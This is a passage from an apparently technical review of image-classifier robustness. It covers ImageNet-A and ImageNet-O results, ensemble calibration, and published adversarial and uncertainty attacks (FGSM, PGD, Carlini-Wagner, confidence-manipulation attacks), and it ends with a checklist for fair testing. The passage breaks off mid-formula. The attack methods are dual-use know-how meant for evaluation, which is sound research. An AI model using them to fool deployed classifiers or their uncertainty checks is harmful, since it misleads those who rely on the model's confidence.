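ImageNet-O contains photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To build it, Hendrycks and colleagues removed those classes from ImageNet-22K, the larger collection that ImageNet belongs to. They kept the remaining photographs that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. Many show something close to a known class. For instance, ImageNet-O contains pictures of Tyrannosaurus rex, and ImageNet has a triceratops class.

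The test mixes these anomalies with ordinary validation photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and measures whether low confidence picks out the anomalies. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so there are 10,000 ordinary photographs. The chance level of the AUPR is the share of anomalies among all the photographs:

2,000 / (2,000 + 10,000) = 16.67%

If a network were more confident about every anomaly than about any ordinary photograph, its AUPR would be 8.8%, the lowest possible value.

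### How single networks scored

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.15% | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% | 18.0% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6% | 19.5% |
| DeiT-small | 19.1% | 20.9% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 24.8% |

Ordinary classifiers correctly label about 90% of normal photographs of the same 200 classes, about as well as people do on ImageNet-A. The ResNet-50's AUPR is slightly below chance, so its confidence did not help find the anomalies.

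Changes to training helped much less than changes to the architecture. Data augmentation, which alters or blends the training pictures, raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by about 5 percentage points at best. Adversarial training, meant to make a network less sensitive to small perturbations, lowered accuracy to 1.68%. DeiT, a vision transformer, did best, although its training also included heavy augmentation.

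These results are now outdated. As early as 2019, Orhan measured 61.0% accuracy on ImageNet-A for a large network pretrained on about a billion Instagram images. *Plex* (2022), which presents a family of large pretrained models, reports that accuracy on ImageNet-A kept improving with model size. There is little evidence on models from 2025 and 2026, so neither 28% nor 61% is a reliable estimate of current accuracy.

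ImageNet-O has also become less useful as training sets have grown. Hendrycks and colleagues advise using it only for models trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its pictures come from ImageNet-22K, so the test becomes trivial for a model trained on that collection. A model pretrained on billions of web images has probably seen many of the same kinds of object, so a good score may reflect familiarity with them rather than an ability to recognise when an object is unfamiliar.

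### Calibration on ImageNet-A

The calibration appendix of *Natural Adversarial Examples* uses the root-mean-square calibration error and AURRA, the average accuracy as a model answers a growing share of the images. It plots how model size and self-attention affect the two measures but doesn't list the values. Orhan gives values for five networks, and the table below shows three of them. The last column is the AURRA that a perfect ordering would reach at the same accuracy.

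| ResNeXt-101 network | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | AURRA | Highest possible AURRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet only | 10.2% | 54.5% | 12.3% | 33% |
| Same size, Instagram first | 45.4% | 26.8% | 66.3% | 81% |
| Largest, Instagram first | 61.0% | 17.6% | 82.4% | 91% |

If a model's confidence were random, its AURRA would equal its accuracy on average. The first network's AURRA is only about 2 points above its accuracy, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The second network has the same architecture, but its AURRA is 21 points above its accuracy.

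The Instagram pictures also halved the calibration error, but the network may not have become less confident. Its accuracy rose by 35 points and its calibration error fell by 28, so the extra accuracy is enough to explain the improvement. An ensemble that is more accurate than its members can also have a lower calibration error without being less confident, so calibration error on ImageNet-A should be reported with mean confidence and accuracy.

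### Ensembles on ImageNet-O

Few studies have measured ensembles directly on these photographs. The most useful measurements are in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022). The paper compares single networks with ordinary ensembles of four networks and with its own design, the packed ensemble, which needs less computation than an ordinary ensemble.

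A packed ensemble is one network whose channels are split into separate groups, so several small subnetworks run in parallel without sharing weights. With M subnetworks and a width factor α, each subnetwork is α/M times as wide as the original network. The number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to the square of its width, so the ensemble has M × (α/M)² = α²/M times as many weights as the original network. With four subnetworks, α = 2 gives as many weights as the original network, and α = 3 gives 2.25 times as many.

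The table shows how well each model separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-O images and from pictures of textures that were not selected to fool a network. It also gives calibration errors on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects.

| Model | AUROC, ImageNet-O | AUROC, textures | Calibration error, ImageNet | Calibration error, ImageNet-R |
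|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, single | 0.508 | 0.809 | 12.1% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, ensemble of four | 0.525 | 0.834 | 23.3% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, packed (α = 3) | 0.684 | 0.882 | 18.0% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50x4, single | 0.602 | 0.826 | 2.2% | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50x4, ensemble of four | 0.627 | 0.856 | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| ResNet-50x4, packed (α = 2) | 0.699 | 0.881 | 10.3% | 7.5% |

The ordinary ensemble of four ResNet-50s was hardly better than guessing on ImageNet-O. Averaging raised the AUROC by 0.017 on ImageNet-O, which closed 3% of the distance to a perfect score, and by 0.025 on textures, which closed 13%. A single larger network helped more than the ensemble on ImageNet-O, reaching an AUROC of 0.602.

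Even the small gain may not come from averaging, because Laurent and colleagues scored the single networks by confidence and these ensembles by mutual information, which measures disagreement between members. The choice of score can matter more than the use of an ensemble. When they used a packed ensemble of four to separate CIFAR-100 pictures from pictures of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.771 with mutual information, 0.806 with confidence and 0.856 with the highest output before the softmax. A fair test would have scored both the single network and the ensemble by confidence, and reported mutual information separately.

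The packed ensembles did much better than the ordinary ones when both used the same score, so the choice of score does not explain the difference. Size doesn't explain it either, because the larger packed ensemble has about as many weights as one ordinary network of its kind. Perhaps small subnetworks disagree more about strange objects, but the comparison does not test this. The ImageNet results also have no standard errors. Even the better packed ensemble would have to flag 79% of the ordinary photographs to catch 95% of the anomalies.

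Laurent and colleagues report an AUPR of 3.6% for the single ResNet-50 and 3.7% for the ensemble, far below the 16.2% in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. However, the chance level for AUPR depends on the mix of images in each test. Laurent and colleagues probably used all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs as the ordinary images, which would put their chance level at 2,000 / 52,000 = 3.8%. All three results would then be close to chance for their own tests, while the smaller packed ensemble's 9.9% would be more than twice the chance level.

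The ResNet-50 ensemble was worse calibrated than the single network on ordinary photographs but better calibrated on artistic renditions, so testing on only one set would be misleading about the other. On the photographs, the ensemble was 1.4 percentage points more accurate, but its calibration error was nearly twice as high. It was almost certainly underconfident there, because averaging cannot raise confidence above the members' average. On the renditions, where accuracy was only about 24%, its lower confidence was closer to its accuracy.

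### Ensembles on ImageNet-A

The evidence for ImageNet-A is even weaker. *Plex* reports calibration error averaged over six sets of images, including ImageNet-A. The Plex models improved on a plain pretrained model by roughly 3%, but this is weak evidence about ensembling on natural adversarial images because the other five sets may account for the improvement. The vision models also have a modified last layer that represents noise in the labels, so ensembling is not the only difference between them and the plain model.

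Nor do the Plex models contain an ensemble in the usual sense. They use BatchEnsemble, a cheap method in which the members share almost all their weights. Member m has the weight matrix

Wₘ = W ∘ (rₘ sₘᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, W is common to all members, and rₘ and sₘ are two vectors that belong to member m. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the members share a million weights and each has only 2,000 numbers of its own.

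BatchEnsemble may leave its members too little room to disagree. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), the members' disagreement stayed close to zero in every setting, and calibration improved only marginally. Laurent and colleagues also found a small improvement on CIFAR-10, where calibration error was 3.5% for a single ResNet-18 and 3.1% for BatchEnsemble, compared with 0.8% for four separate networks. On ImageNet-O, however, their ResNet-50 version of BatchEnsemble reached an AUROC of 0.552, above the 0.525 of the ensemble of separate networks. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know whether that difference is more than chance.

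*Plex* includes ordinary ensembles in a related test, telling ImageNet photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes. Nobody selected these scenes to fool a network, so they should be easier for an ensemble than ImageNet-O.

| Model | AUROC by confidence | AUROC by entropy | AUROC by highest score before the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single large network | 0.828 | 0.855 | 0.880 |
| Ensemble of three large networks | 0.834 | 0.863 | 0.834 |

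Averaging added less than 0.01 when the ensemble and the single network used the same score, either confidence or entropy. Using the single network's logits, the values before the softmax, added 0.05 without extra computation. This is worth trying on one network before using an ensemble to detect unfamiliar photographs.

### Why the members may agree

Networks with very different designs fail on ImageNet-A. AlexNet's accuracy is 1.77% and VGG-19's is 2.11%, although Hendrycks and colleagues used neither network to filter the images. They also tried to give a ResNet-50 different weaknesses by training it to recognise scenes, which should lead it to look for different features, before training it on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 1.56%, lower than without the scene training.

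Their examples suggest that the common errors come from associations in the training pictures. Networks predict hummingbirds from hummingbird feeders, shovels from snow, and garbage trucks from dumpsters. Ensemble members that train on the same pictures can all learn these associations, whatever their random starting weights, and will then predict the same wrong class.

Some errors look much less stable. In a video of a swimming alligator, the predicted class changed from frame to frame between a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. If a slight movement can change the prediction that much, different starting weights might too, and averaging the networks' predictions would then lower confidence. The limit of 15 photographs per confusion may also have removed some of the most systematic mistakes, leaving ImageNet-A with a larger share of unstable errors than a random sample would have.

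Low accuracy alone doesn't show which kind dominates, because networks that misclassify the same photograph may still choose different classes. We can easily calculate how much this matters. Suppose that five members each have 60% confidence and 10% accuracy, roughly like the ImageNet-trained network that Orhan tested, and that any member that chooses a different class from the ensemble gives 5% to the ensemble's top class.

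| Members choosing the ensemble's top class | Ensemble confidence |
|---|---|
| Five | 60% |
| Four | 49% |
| Three | 38% |
| One, with five different choices | 16% |

When accuracy is near 10%, ordinary disagreement among members reduces the ensemble's overconfidence, but the ensemble stays badly overconfident unless almost every member picks a different class. A tester can measure agreement by taking the photographs that two members both get wrong and counting how often they choose the same class.

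Shared pretraining probably makes ensemble members agree more often. *Plex* compares ensembles of four networks that all start from the same pretrained network with ensembles of four that were pretrained separately. A single network scored 92.71 points on a combined measure of uncertainty tasks. The ensemble with shared pretraining scored 0.12 points higher, and the one with separate pretraining scored 0.73 points higher. Most of the benefit came from the separate pretraining, which also takes the most compute.

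In *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles*, Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues (2021) also built ensembles from a single pretrained network. The members were vision transformers that send each part of an image to a few specialised subnetworks. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, averaging four members cut calibration error by 8% to 35%, depending on network size. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, an ensemble of five separately trained networks cut it by about 60%. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ and the pretrained networks were better calibrated to begin with.

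Roschewitz and colleagues found good results for ensembles on realistic shifts, but those results don't show whether ensembles reduce overconfidence on ImageNet-A. The shifts they tested included new locations, new subgroups within a class, and drawings in place of photographs. Such changes make errors more likely, but they don't select for images that a network gets wrong, as ImageNet-A does.

### The bias of filtering against one architecture

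A network that helped select a dataset's images cannot be scored fairly on them. The two ResNet-50s used to filter ImageNet-A would get almost nothing right on it, because it excludes photographs they classified correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 has different weights, but it probably shares more of their errors than a network with a different architecture does.

Suppose that networks A and B each misclassify 100 of 1,000 photographs, and that 60 of these errors are on the same photographs. If a tester keeps only the 100 photographs that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. If the tester had filtered with B instead, the scores would be reversed.

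This makes the comparison of architectures on ImageNet-A hard to interpret. AlexNet makes nearly twice as many errors as a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on ImageNet-A their accuracies are 1.77% and 2.17%. The ImageNet-A photographs may be too hard for both models, or the filter may have lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy. The same doubt applies to the rise from 2.17% for the ResNet-50 to 14.6% for the Res2Net-50, which has redesigned building blocks. Some of that rise is probably real, since deeper ResNets also do better, but some may occur because the Res2Net-50 is less similar to the model used for filtering.

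The ImageNet-A filter removed a photograph if either of two ResNet-50s classified it correctly, so it removed the photographs on which one network could have corrected the other. An ensemble of newly trained ResNet-50s may therefore gain less accuracy on ImageNet-A than on an unfiltered set of equally difficult photographs. ImageNet-A may also make an ensemble that mixes architectures look better than it is, because the filter did not test photographs against the other architectures.

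ImageNet-O has the same bias in its confidence values. Each photograph was included because one ResNet-50 was highly confident about it, and part of that confidence was due to chance. Another network will tend to be less confident on the same photographs even if it is no better at detecting unfamiliar objects. If an ensemble is compared with the network used to select the photographs, this drop will look like an effect of averaging. The right baseline is the average confidence of the ensemble's members, provided none of them was used in the selection.

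Testers who build their own collection can avoid most of these problems by filtering with an architecture that none of the compared models uses. If that isn't possible, they can filter the same pool of photographs with each architecture and report each collection's results separately. They should also keep a random sample of the unfiltered pool. An ensemble that is better calibrated on the filtered photographs but underconfident on the sample has the same problem as the ResNet-50 ensemble that Laurent and colleagues tested, and the filtered photographs alone would not reveal it.

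## Testing against deliberate attacks

The photographs in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O are the same for every model tested. But an attacker can study a specific ensemble and then compute a change to each image that misleads that ensemble.

### The perturbation budget and the basic attacks

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) lists three common ways to measure a change: the number of pixels it alters, its Euclidean length, and the largest change to any one pixel value. Nearly all the experiments below use the third. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual budgets are 0.3 for handwritten digits, 0.1 for Fashion MNIST, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which is 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

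The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L shows how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. FGSM moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and if they all affect the loss equally, changing them all this way has 3,072 times the effect of changing one. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their total effect is typically about √3,072, or 55, times the effect of one. The attack is therefore about 55 times as strong as noise of the same size.

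Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the clipping brings back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. The gradient is recomputed at each step because it changes as the input changes. In *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024), an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 24% accuracy against a one-step attack and under 5% against a 40-step attack.

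An attacker can also choose how confident the wrong answer will be. Carlini and Wagner's attack picks a target class t and minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(maxₖ≠ₜ sₖ − sₜ, −κ)

where the sₖ are the scores before the softmax and c balances the two terms. The second term stops falling once the target's score leads all the others by κ. With ten classes, a lead of 5 guarantees at least 94% confidence in the wrong class, and a lead of 10 guarantees 99.96%.

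### Transferred attacks and attacks on the whole ensemble

A perturbation computed on one network often fools another, which researchers call transfer. But if a tester computes the attack on one member of an ensemble, the other members may be less affected and outvote the one that fails. The ensemble then looks robust even though the attack didn't target most of its members.

An attack on the whole ensemble uses the loss of the averaged prediction, −log((1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y)), where pₘ(y) is the probability that member m gives to the right class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the members' own gradients:

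∇L_ensemble = Σₘ wₘ ∇Lₘ, with wₘ = pₘ(y) / Σⱼ pⱼ(y)

The weights are larger for members that still give the right answer. Some testers weight the members' gradients equally instead, which Feng and colleagues describe as a weaker attack for the usual losses.

For example, suppose an attack on a two-class problem has already fooled two of five members. Those two give the right class a probability of 0.01, and the other three give it 0.9. The average is 0.54, so the ensemble is still right. The cross-entropy gradient pushes on each member's scores in proportion to 1 − pₘ(y), so equal averaging puts 87% of the push on the two members that are already wrong. With the correct weights, 93% goes to the three that are still right.

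In *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018) gave early evidence that ensembles resist attacks. They averaged ten networks that differed only in the randomness of their training, and attacked them using either one network's gradient or the equally weighted average of all ten gradients. The table shows accuracy.

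| Test | Single network | Ensemble, one member's gradient | Ensemble, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Digits, one step | 37.9% | 61.0% | 45.2% |
| Digits, eight steps | 9.1% | 65.2% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 79.8% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, one step | 17.8% | 45.4% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, eight steps | 11.9% | 52.3% | 68.3% |

Testing an ensemble with one-step attacks that must transfer from one member to the others makes it look better than it is. On digits, the ensemble leads a single network by 23 points when the attack uses one member's gradient, but by 7 points when it uses the gradients of all ten members.

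With eight steps, however, the attack using all ten members' gradients was weaker than the attack using only one. This result is suspect because an attacker who knows all ten members can always use the gradient of just one, so full knowledge cannot make the best attack weaker. The ensemble's true accuracy on digits at this budget is therefore at most 65.2%, even though the last column shows a higher figure. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the members' gradients pointed towards different maxima and interfered with each other.

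Their settings probably made this worse. The eight steps of 0.025 add up to the budget of 0.2, so a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. A single reversal leaves it at 0.15. The equal weighting would also have wasted effort on members that were already wrong. More steps and the correct weights might have removed much of the apparent robustness. These experiments also measured accuracy, not confidence.

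### Disagreement as an attack detector

An ensemble that cannot classify attacked images correctly might still detect them. Smith and Gal tested this with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units, normally only during training. Leaving it on at prediction time gives a different answer on each pass, so one network can approximate an ensemble. They adapted an ImageNet network to tell cats from dogs, ran 20 passes per image, and checked which scores separated attacked images from clean and noisy ones.

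Against an iterated attack, the AUROC was 0.73 for mutual information, which measures disagreement between passes, and 0.07 for entropy. The entropy result is far below the chance level of 0.5, which means the network was more certain about attacked pictures than about the rest. A detector that flagged unusually low entropy would have scored 0.93 in that test, but an attacker could easily avoid it by stopping sooner.

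Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, also tested an ensemble on the cats and dogs, using a different architecture. Disagreement reached an AUROC of 0.63 for one dropout network and 0.77 for an ensemble of five. They explain that a dropout network's uncertainty has "holes", regions far from the training data where the network is confident by accident. The ensemble does better because separately trained networks have holes in different places, so together they cover some of them.

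This evidence is now mostly of historical interest. Feng and colleagues found that Smith and Gal's code cropped the noisy images wrongly, applied the softmax twice and let statistics leak between test images. With these errors corrected, the detector did no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over total entropy. The ensemble result may have the same errors, because Gal and Smith followed the same set-up.

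### Attackers who know about the detector

Even a sound version of these tests would cover only attackers who ignore the detector. Carlini and Wagner describe three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but can't access it, and so trains a copy, attacks that, and relies on the attack also working on the original. A perfect-knowledge attacker has full access to the system, including the detector's weights.

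Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and defeated all of them. One defence retrained the classifier with an extra class for attacked images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of the defence. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, with perturbations that were on average only 10% larger than those needed to fool the undefended network.

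A detector based on dropout resisted attack better. It flagged images whose predictions varied too much across dropout passes, and on CIFAR-10 it caught 96% of attacks with 1% false alarms. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, report that Carlini and Wagner got past it 98% of the time, but needed notably large perturbations. Forcing attackers to use larger perturbations has some value, provided the tester reports how large they had to be.

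Uncertainty scores are easy to attack because they are smooth functions of the members' probabilities, so an attacker can compute their gradients too. One way is to maximise

L(x′, y) − λ · U(x′)

where U is the uncertainty score and λ sets its importance. Feng and colleagues found that two stages worked better than such a sum. Their attack takes 40 steps to make the answer wrong, then 40 more to lower the uncertainty, without leaving the budget around the original image.

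Results on Gaussian processes reversed in the same way. These are Bayesian models of functions, usually designed to be less certain far from the training data. *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017) found that even untuned uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial images in many settings. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018), the same researchers optimised the attack for low uncertainty as well, requiring over 95% confidence in the wrong class and no more uncertainty than on the original image. The resulting images also fooled Bayesian neural networks, with high confidence and low uncertainty, whereas high-confidence attacks computed on ordinary networks did not. An attacker may therefore be able to defeat an uncertainty threshold without access to the model, by optimising the attack against a substitute model's confidence and uncertainty.

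### Attacks that leave the prediction alone

An attacker may not need to change any predictions. If a company approves only the loan applications its model is most sure about, someone can do damage by making the model surest about its mistakes. Galil and El-Yaniv designed an uncertainty attack for this purpose:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence in its predicted class.
2. If the prediction is right, take one step that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, take one step that raises it.
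3. If the predicted class changes, halve the step and try again, up to 15 times.

The attack leaves accuracy unchanged, so a company that monitors only accuracy won't notice it. The attacker needs to know which predictions are correct. An attacker without the labels could use another accurate model's predictions instead.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested single ResNet-50 networks and ensembles of them on ImageNet. The table gives their area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, lower is better) against an attacker with full access.

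| Model | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.065 | 0.177 | 0.533 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.064 | 0.155 | 0.523 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 |

At the larger budget, which is little more than one brightness step out of 255, every model's AURC gets about eight times worse. The five-member ensemble is wrong on 22.4% of the images, so a random ordering would give it an AURC of 0.224, and the worst possible ordering would give 0.559. The attack raises its AURC to 0.523, so ordering the images by confidence is much worse than ordering them at random.

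Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that larger ensembles are more resilient. This clearly holds at the smaller budget, where AURC rises 3.8-fold for the single network and 2.1-fold for the ensemble of ten, but the benefit nearly vanishes at the larger budget. The smaller budget is also rather artificial. It is about an eighth of one brightness step, so saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file would round the perturbation away.

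They also transferred the attack from other models, which shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. At ε = 0.005, the five-member ensemble's AURC was 0.182 (better than a random ordering) when the attack came from networks of other architectures, and 0.279 (worse than random) when it came from other ResNet-50s. A single ResNet-50 had an AURC of 0.437 under a transferred attack. The ensemble's AURC was therefore 36% lower than the single network's when the attack came from ResNet-50s, compared with a 6% difference when the attacker had full access.

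Ledda and colleagues distinguish two aims. An underconfidence attack makes a model doubt everything, so that people waste time checking its answers or stop using it. An overconfidence attack removes the doubt, which does most harm when the answer is wrong or the input is unfamiliar. They implemented the second in three ways:

- The minimum variance attack directly lowers the variance of the members' predictions.
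- The auto-target attack pushes the average prediction towards the most likely wrong class.
- The stabilising attack pushes it towards whichever class is already most likely.

In the second of these, variance rises while the prediction changes from the right class to the wrong one, and falls only afterwards. A tester who stops as soon as the class changes will overrate the detector, because the attack is easiest to detect at that point.

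Ledda and colleagues ran 150-step attacks on ensembles of five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The ensembles began with about as much uncertainty as comparable dropout networks, but under perturbations of up to 8/255, the variance between members fell to about one millionth, compared with about one ten-thousandth for dropout. The stabilising attack was generally the most effective, although it does not use variance in its objective. Ledda and colleagues call the ensemble the least robust of the methods they tested, and suggest that more than five members might help.

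Much of the difference behind that ranking might come from how the methods were tested. An ensemble has five fixed members, so the attacker optimises against the same networks that the tester then measures. Dropout draws new random passes for the measurement, so a perturbation fitted to one set of passes has to work on passes it wasn't fitted to. The difference may also be too small to matter in practice, since a variance of 0.0001 is a spread of about one percentage point, which few people would take as a warning.

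These results also do not contradict Galil and El-Yaniv, who compared ensembles with a single network's confidence. They attacked dropout too, but on other architectures, so their results do not rank it against ensembles. Like Ledda and colleagues, they found that the obvious target is not always the best one to attack. When the dropout networks used entropy as their score, attacking the plain softmax confidence did more damage at larger budgets than attacking the entropy.

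Both methods also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 pictures with 900 from CIFAR-100 and had each model reject the inputs with the highest uncertainty. Without an attack, the models tended to reject the CIFAR-100 pictures first. As the perturbations on those pictures grew, the models began to reject the familiar CIFAR-10 pictures instead.

### Whether Bayesian averaging resists attacks

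Some researchers have argued that averaging over enough networks should stop gradient attacks altogether. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, prove a version of this claim for networks drawn from the Bayesian posterior. The proof has three steps:

1. Realistic images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. With unlimited data, a large enough network reaches zero loss everywhere on that surface. Moving along the surface cannot raise the loss, so any remaining gradient points straight off it.
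2. For every such network there is another that gives the same answers on the surface but has the opposite gradient. The data cannot tell the two apart, so if the prior favours neither, both get the same weight.
3. The opposite gradients cancel, and the average gradient of the loss is zero.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, very large and fully trained networks, exact draws from the posterior, and an uninformative prior. Carbone and colleagues say that nobody can meet these conditions in practice and that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a real network comes to meeting them.

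Even in the limit, a zero gradient on the surface does not by itself show that nearby images are safe. For example, a loss equal to the squared distance from the surface has zero gradient there but rises in every direction away from it. An attacker could start from a slightly altered image, where the gradient is not zero, or use a method that needs no gradients.

The cancellation also requires many networks. In Carbone and colleagues' experiments, the average gradient settled near zero only after about 100 draws. If the members' gradients were independent, averaging five of them would still leave a gradient about 45% as large as a single network's. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that even a tiny remainder can guide FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign. They also expect no protection from bootstrap ensembles, whose members train on random samples of the data, because this sampling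 varies the networks only along the surface. In Strauss and colleagues' experiments, bootstrap ensembles did slightly better under attack than ordinary ones, but the attacks were weak.

Carbone and colleagues tested Bayesian networks on 500 images per dataset with a budget of 0.1. They obtained posterior draws either with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers treat as the gold standard, or with variational inference, a faster approximation. The table shows accuracy under attack and under random changes of plus or minus ε to every pixel.

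| Data and method | Random changes | One step | Iterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Monte Carlo | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Digits, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion MNIST, Monte Carlo | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random perturbations fooled the networks more often than the attacks did. Carbone and colleagues read this as confirming that the gradients had vanished. But it also shows that the attacks missed perturbations within the budget that were more harmful. Researchers call this gradient masking, which means that the gradients stop being informative although the network is still vulnerable.

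Feng and colleagues traced the masking to the code. Very large scores caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to exactly zero. The code also averaged gradients instead of attacking the averaged prediction, and it applied the softmax twice. The loss should range from zero to infinity, but with ten classes a second softmax confines it to between 1.46 for certainty in the right class and 2.46 for certainty in a wrong one. After these corrections, accuracy on digits under a 40-step attack fell from the reported 97.0% to 2.2% for the Monte Carlo networks, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for the variational ones. Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments but not the theorem.

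They then trained their own networks with four Bayesian methods, including dropout and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole model and can sample from its posterior, and used the usual limits on perturbation size. Under the 40-step attack, no method kept more than 7% accuracy on any dataset, and none was clearly better than an ordinary network.

Detection failed almost as completely. Feng and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers and averaged the accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. On this scale, a random detector scores 50%, a perfect one 87.5% and the worst possible one 12.5%. On CIFAR-10, the three methods they could train at that size scored between 77% and 85% against the one-step attack, FGSM. Detection would have appeared to work if they had tested only that attack, but the same methods scored only about 20% against the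 two-stage attack.

The Monte Carlo networks were a partial exception. On handwritten digits, they scored 60% against the two-stage attack, which is better than random, while the other methods scored between 18% and 27%. On Fashion MNIST, the Monte Carlo networks scored 41%. Better inference may therefore help a little with detection. Feng and colleagues could run Monte Carlo only on a network with about 100,000 parameters, so these results don't show how a large network would do.

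None of the four methods was an ordinary deep ensemble, so the evidence about ensembles is indirect, but it gives little reason for optimism. The theorem requires exact draws from the posterior, which even anchored ensembles only approximate, usually with too little variance. Five fixed members are also easier to attack than a continuing supply of random draws.

### A checklist for a fair test

Most of the favourable results above depended on a weak attack or a programming error. Feng and colleagues recommend ways to test Bayesian networks, most of which apply directly to ensembles. The following procedure is based on those recommendations and the other experiments.

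1. **Attack the averaged output.** Compute the gradient of the ensemble's loss through every member, not the loss of one member or the average of the members' losses. If the ensemble outputs probabilities, take their logarithm directly and do not apply the softmax again. Fix all normalisation layers. For dropout, leave the randomness on and average several passes at each step.

2. **Attack the uncertainty score as well.** Run one attack that makes the answer wrong and then lowers the uncertainty, and another that changes only the uncertainty. If the detector uses disagreement or entropy, attack the plain confidence too, because that sometimes works better. Continue after the predicted class changes, and keep the version of the image with the lowest uncertainty.

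3. **Vary the budget.** Plot the results from zero up to a budget at which accuracy collapses. Ensemble size made a clear difference at one of Galil and El-Yaniv's budgets and almost none at another ten times as large, so a single budget can support either conclusion. State the step size and number of steps, and allow enough steps for a pixel to reach the limit even if its direction reverses several times.

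4. **Check for masked gradients.** Gradients of exactly zero are a warning sign. So is an attack that does worse than random noise, an iterated attack that does worse than a single step at the same budget, or an attack on the whole ensemble that does worse than a transferred one. Accuracy that stays high at a very large budget is another. If any of these occurs, attack a single member by itself and try a standard suite such as AutoAttack, which combines several methods.

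5. **Count the worst result for each image.** An image survives only if every attack within the budget fails on it. Reporting each attack's average separately overstates robustness when different attacks succeed on different images.

6. **Report selective prediction.** Give the risk-coverage curve with and without the attack, and put the AURC beside its values for a random and a worst-case ordering. Repeat the test on a mixture of ordinary and unfamiliar images, with perturbations on the unfamiliar ones, since an attacker can make a model reject the wrong half.

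7. **Attack the comparison models equally hard.** Compute a separate attack on each single network from its own gradients, with the same budget and number of steps. Show transferred attacks in a separate column, labelled with the models they came from. They are useful for estimating the risk from an outsider who cannot obtain the ensemble's weights, but they do not measure the worst case.

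## Making confidence hold up under attack

Defences against these attacks differ in how much assurance they give. Some are supported mainly by an argument that attacks should be harder, and a few of those have already failed. Adversarial training has held up better, but only against the attacks people have tried. A certificate proves a limit on the damage that any perturbation up to a given size can do.

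### Softer labels for easily attacked images

Qin and colleagues found that networks tend to be most overconfident about the images that are easiest to attack. They measured the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction on each test image, then split the images into ten equal groups by the size of that perturbation. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally smaller for images that were harder to attack, although on ImageNet the most easily attacked group was fairly well calibrated.

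Their label smoothing method uses this pattern. Let qᵣ be the probability that the training labels in group r give to the right class. After each pass through the training data, the method updates it:

qᵣ ← qᵣ − α (confᵣ − accᵣ)

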